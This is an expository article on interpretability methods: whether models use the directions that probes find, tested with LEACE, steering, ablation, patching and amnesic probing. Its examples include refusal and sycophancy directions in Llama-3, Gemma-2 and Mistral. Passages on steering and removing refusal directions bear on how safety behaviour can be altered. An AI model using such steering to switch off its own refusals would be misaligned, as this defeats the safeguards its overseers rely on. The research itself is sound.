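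The most convincing test used LEACE to erase truth from one kind of statement at a time. Probes for that kind fell to chance, while probes trained on the other kinds remained perfect on their own data. For a two-valued label, LEACE removes only one dimension. If the difference between the means of true and false statements had been parallel for every kind, erasing one would have erased them all, so at least some of these differences point in different directions. The result doesn't show how far apart the directions are, because a probe can be perfect even when the remaining difference is small, if there is little noise along it.

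Ying and colleagues also tested the effects of changing activations in Llama-3.1-8B. Directions specific to one dataset raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects change the odds by about 5% and 7%. Ying and colleagues propose that the general direction could just be a mixture of the specific ones. It would then lie within the space they already span and wouldn't count as an additional direction, even though the opposite signs might suggest two mechanisms.

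## Does the model use the direction that the new probe found?

To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the model's output.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

The probe may have learned a shortcut, such as alarming words, that plays no part in the model's refusals.

The probe may also compute something that the model itself never computes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) warns that a very complex probe may have largely learned the task itself. A linear probe is less likely to do this, but it still adds up coordinates using weights from its own training. In the correlated-noise example, the best probe subtracts most of the second unit from the first. If the next layer reads only the first unit, the model never makes that subtraction.

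Finally, a network may encode features of its input that it doesn't need, as in the experiment that Belinkov cites. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. In one type of network, probes predicted tense with 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing.

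Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the two figures were 63.1% and 63.8%. A fine-tuned language model likewise keeps most of the features it had before fine-tuning, and a new probe may find one of those features.

In a further test, networks were trained to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c into a random half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. These probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers. Networks with fewer units encoded less of the irrelevant information.

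### Adding, removing and copying

Besides steering and ablation, researchers can copy activations from another run (patching). The three methods can give different answers about the same direction.

Suppose a layer has two units, with activations of (1, 2) for a harmless prompt and (4, 2) for a harmful one. The next layer adds the two activations, and the model refuses if the sum is at least 4.5. The table shows what happens when a researcher changes only the second activation.

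| Change to the second unit | Sum, harmless | Sum, harmful | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | Harmful |
| Add 3 | 6 | 9 | Both |
| Set to 0 | 1 | 4 | Neither |
| Copy from the other prompt | 3 | 6 | Harmful |

The second unit has the same value for both prompts, so the model can't be using it to tell them apart. Steering along it still makes the model refuse the harmless prompt, because steering pushes the unit to values that never occur naturally and the next layer responds to them. Setting the unit to zero also changes the model's behaviour, because zero doesn't occur naturally either. Copying the unit's value from one prompt to the other correctly shows no effect, as would setting it to its average of 2.

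Ablation and patching can also miss a direction that the model uses. If two units both encode harm and the model refuses when either is high, it will still refuse harmful prompts when only one of them is changed.

### Steering towards answers the model got wrong

Ravulapalli and Chadha also used their entity-and-task prompts to compare probes' predictions with models' answers. On the final version of Pythia-1.4B, a probe identified the right task in 95.3% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing among the six tasks in each prompt. This accuracy alone does not show that the model has the answer but loses it before the output.

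They give a counterexample. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, A and B. Its score for A is always 0, and its score for B is −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The model always answers A because A always has the higher score. A probe that identifies the right answer is correct on every one of the model's errors, but the right answer can also be read from the score for B. The information reached the output scores, and the model went wrong only because it chose the answer with the higher score.

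To test for such cases, they trained one decoder on the model's final activation and another on its scores for the 25 candidate tasks. Among 193 errors at the last checkpoint, the activation decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the score decoder 18.1%, so they detected no advantage for the activation. But both figures are close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among the tasks in the prompt, so the test had little chance of detecting information that was in the activation but missing from the scores. The decoders had only 20 training examples per task, and the test prompts used new wording.

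They also steered the models by adding a vector half as long as the activation. They used the probe's weights to construct the vector's direction, which led from the task the model had named to a target task. The table compares the share of errors this corrected when the target was the right answer or the probe's answer with the share corrected by an equally long vector in a random direction.

| Model and training step | Right answer as target | Probe's answer as target | Random direction |
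|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B, 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B, 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

The directions clearly had a specific effect by the end of training. Steering towards the probe's answer raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on all trials from 32.3% to 75.3%. At step 8,000, the same steering had slightly lowered accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%, so counting only the errors it corrected would have been misleading.

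Ravulapalli and Chadha say this doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction. A push of this size may take the activation far outside its normal range. It might also promote the name of the target task directly, whether or not the model normally produces its answer that way.

A random direction is a weak control for testing whether the model uses the probe's direction, because in thousands of dimensions it hardly overlaps with anything that affects the output. Steering towards a meaningful but wrong answer is more informative. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried this on models that tracked variables in real Python programs, and steering towards wrong values also corrected errors in every model. In the clearest case, steering towards the probe's value corrected 49% of errors, and steering towards a wrong value corrected 33%.

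### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a grammatical property when it predicts words. They removed the property from BERT's last layer with iterative nullspace projection, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

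| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

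A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy (always guessing the more common class gives 59.3%), but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at random was almost as harmful.

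The phrase result also depends on whether the input includes the word BERT has to predict, as it did in these tests. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries when it predicts a hidden word.

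Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that removing a probe's direction can also damage other features. Suppose a network detects contradictions between sentences, and contradictory sentences often contain words such as "never". A probe for those words may also give weight to features of contradiction, in which case removing its direction makes the network worse at detecting contradictions. They prove that this can happen even if the features of the words alone separate the classes perfectly. A probe trained to maximize the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples will use any other feature that increases that distance.

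Researchers tested amnesic probing on classifiers that they had trained to ignore a property by keeping its value the same in every training example. Removing the property should therefore have made no difference. But when the property was correlated with the task label in the data used to train the probes, repeated removal reduced the contradiction classifier's accuracy to chance. Amnesic probing would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that the classifier used the property. Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. In one synthetic test, after several rounds of removal, changing the length of a sentence changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, though the original classifier had ignored length.

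The random-direction control can't rule out that the removal also took out other information, because random directions are unlikely to hit the features that matter for the task. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the later layers the removed labels and fine-tuned them. Word prediction recovered for part of speech and named entities, but it reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so that removal had evidently taken out other information too.

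For a two-valued property, removing the difference between the two class means is enough to stop every linear probe from detecting the property, and it would do less damage than removing hundreds of directions. The objection still applies, though, because the mean difference includes any feature that correlates with the property.

### A necessity check for safety probes

In an informal post, a researcher proposes requiring safety probes to pass a removal test as well as detect and steer behaviour. The researcher tested refusal in Llama-3, Gemma-2 and Mistral-7B, and sycophancy in Llama-3, comparing the mean-difference direction with logistic-regression weights each time. Steering worked in every case, but removal often didn't.

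In Llama-3, removing either the probe's weight vector or the mean difference reduced refusals, but only removing the mean difference reduced sycophancy. In Gemma-2, removing the weight vector reduced refusals, but removing the mean difference increased them by 3 percentage points. In Mistral, removing the weight vector failed to reduce the behaviour at three of four checkpoints. Removing the mean difference also failed, which is unsurprising because its AUROC was only 0.49, about chance.

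The post attributes the failures of the mean difference to unrelated features, such as length or formality, that differ between the classes. To correct for this, it removes the direction of greatest variation within the classes and then recomputes the mean difference. In Gemma-2, the recomputed direction had a cosine of 0.54 with the original, and removing it reduced refusals by 17 points.

The proposed check uses the original mean difference if this cosine is at least 0.80 and the recomputed one otherwise. It then removes the chosen direction and requires the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour to exclude zero. In 22 test cases, the check found a working direction in all 17 where one existed and gave a warning in the other five. But the researcher chose the 0.80 threshold on these same cases, so the check still needs testing on other models and properties.

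When removing a direction has no effect, this is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it than the post suggests. As the previous section showed, removing a weight vector can leave almost all of the mean difference in place, so Llama-3 may use a sycophancy direction even though removing the logistic-regression weights had no effect. The post also acknowledges that other parts of the model may restore what a researcher removes.

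### Has the representation changed, or the way the model reads it?

A model's answers may change because it represents the input differently, or because it uses the same representation differently. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tried to distinguish these explanations in six open base models and their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to act as assistants. The models had to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Laubrock measured how well the probes and the models' answers each separated the two classes (d′), scoring the answers by the difference in log-probability between the two answer words.

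On authorship, probes separated the classes well, but the models' answers were often near chance or worse. Laubrock then trained probes on one version of each model and tested them on the other. He standardised each version's activations separately, so a shift or rescaling of individual coordinates could not create a gap in probe performance between versions.

At the tokens of the text being judged, these transferred probes lost at most 0.15 in separation on average at any depth, compared with probes trained on the same version. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Many probes at the text tokens had the highest measurable score, which could hide changes. The short chat messages did not have this problem, and the largest loss there was only 0.16. A gap between fixed and retrained probes can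 therefore appear at the answer position even when the representation of the text has changed little.

Another of Laubrock's experiments shows that such a gap doesn't establish that the model has learned to use the property. He fine-tuned the base model OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with almost 2,000 questions about the authorship of news texts, which had correct labels in one condition and random labels in another. The table gives results on separate newspaper texts, with the gap measured at the last token in the upper third of the layers.

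| Added authorship questions | Separation of the model's answers | Fixed-retrained gap in separation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.86 |

The model could not learn a valid way to judge authorship from random labels, and its answers stayed at chance. The gap was still about four times as large as it was without the added questions. Retrained probes did about as well after each kind of training as they did on the base model. From the probe scores alone, someone might have concluded that the model trained on random labels had learned to use a new authorship direction.

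Laubrock copied activations between versions to locate the changes. He ran one version on a prompt, saved its activations at selected tokens and one layer, and substituted them for the other version's activations on the same prompt. If copying the activations at the text's tokens transfers the change in answers, the two versions represent the text differently at that layer. If only copying activations at later tokens transfers it, the versions differ in what they have computed from the text by that point.

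In one model, Apertus, supervised fine-tuning lowered the separation of the answers about authorship from 0.43 to −0.04 on textbook summaries. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations on the text into the base model at layer 16 of 32 left the base model's separation at 0.43. Copying the activations after the text lowered it to −0.42. Copying the text activations below layer 14 did transfer part of the change, so a test at layer 16 alone would have missed a change in how Apertus processes the text.

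Probes at the last token distinguished true from false negated statements perfectly in both Apertus and OLMo 2, before and after fine-tuning. The base models' answers were much worse, with separations of −0.88 in Apertus and 0.80 in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning raised the separation to 4.54 in Apertus, the maximum the test could measure, and to 3.36 in OLMo 2.

In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's later layers could already use the better representation. In Apertus, the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%, while the activations after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. Fine-tuning therefore mainly changed the statement's representation in OLMo 2, while in Apertus it mainly changed how the model used that representation. The perfect probe scores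 could not show this difference.

These patches replace whole activations, including all the information accumulated at the chosen tokens in earlier layers. They show where a change occurs, but not which computation caused it or whether the direction found by a probe is responsible.

### What would show that the model learned and uses a new direction?

A researcher can test a single direction by copying only the component along it. Let x be the updated model's activation for a harmful prompt, x′ its activation for a closely matched harmless prompt, and u the new direction. The changed activation is

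x + (x′·u − x·u)u

This gives the activation a naturally occurring value along u and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. The mean difference over matched prompts is again usually a better choice for u than the probe's weight vector.

Suppose the updated model refuses 90% of harmful prompts, and this change lowers the rate to 45%. Equal-sized changes along control directions should have much less effect. The controls could follow Laubrock's steering tests, which used random directions from the 20-dimensional subspace where activations varied most, as well as differences between the means of random halves of each class. If only u has a large effect, the updated model probably relies on it for refusals.

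To show that the update created this reliance, the researcher has to make the same change in the old model. If the old model's refusals fall by a similar amount, it already used the direction, and retraining the probe only helped the researcher find it. If they don't fall, the old model's activations may not differ along u, or its later layers may not use the difference.

The researcher can distinguish these possibilities by measuring the class difference along u in the old model. They can also copy the updated model's values along u into the old model for the same prompts. If the old model then behaves like the updated one, its later layers could already use the direction, and the update mainly changed the representation. If it doesn't, the later layers may have changed too.

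To attribute either change to particular training examples, the researcher also needs the baseline described earlier, a copy of the model updated without those examples. Laubrock's random-label condition suggests a second comparison, with a copy trained on the same inputs but with uninformative labels. If the class difference along u and the effect of copying it appear only after training with the correct labels, the model has probably learned the direction from those labels and uses it.
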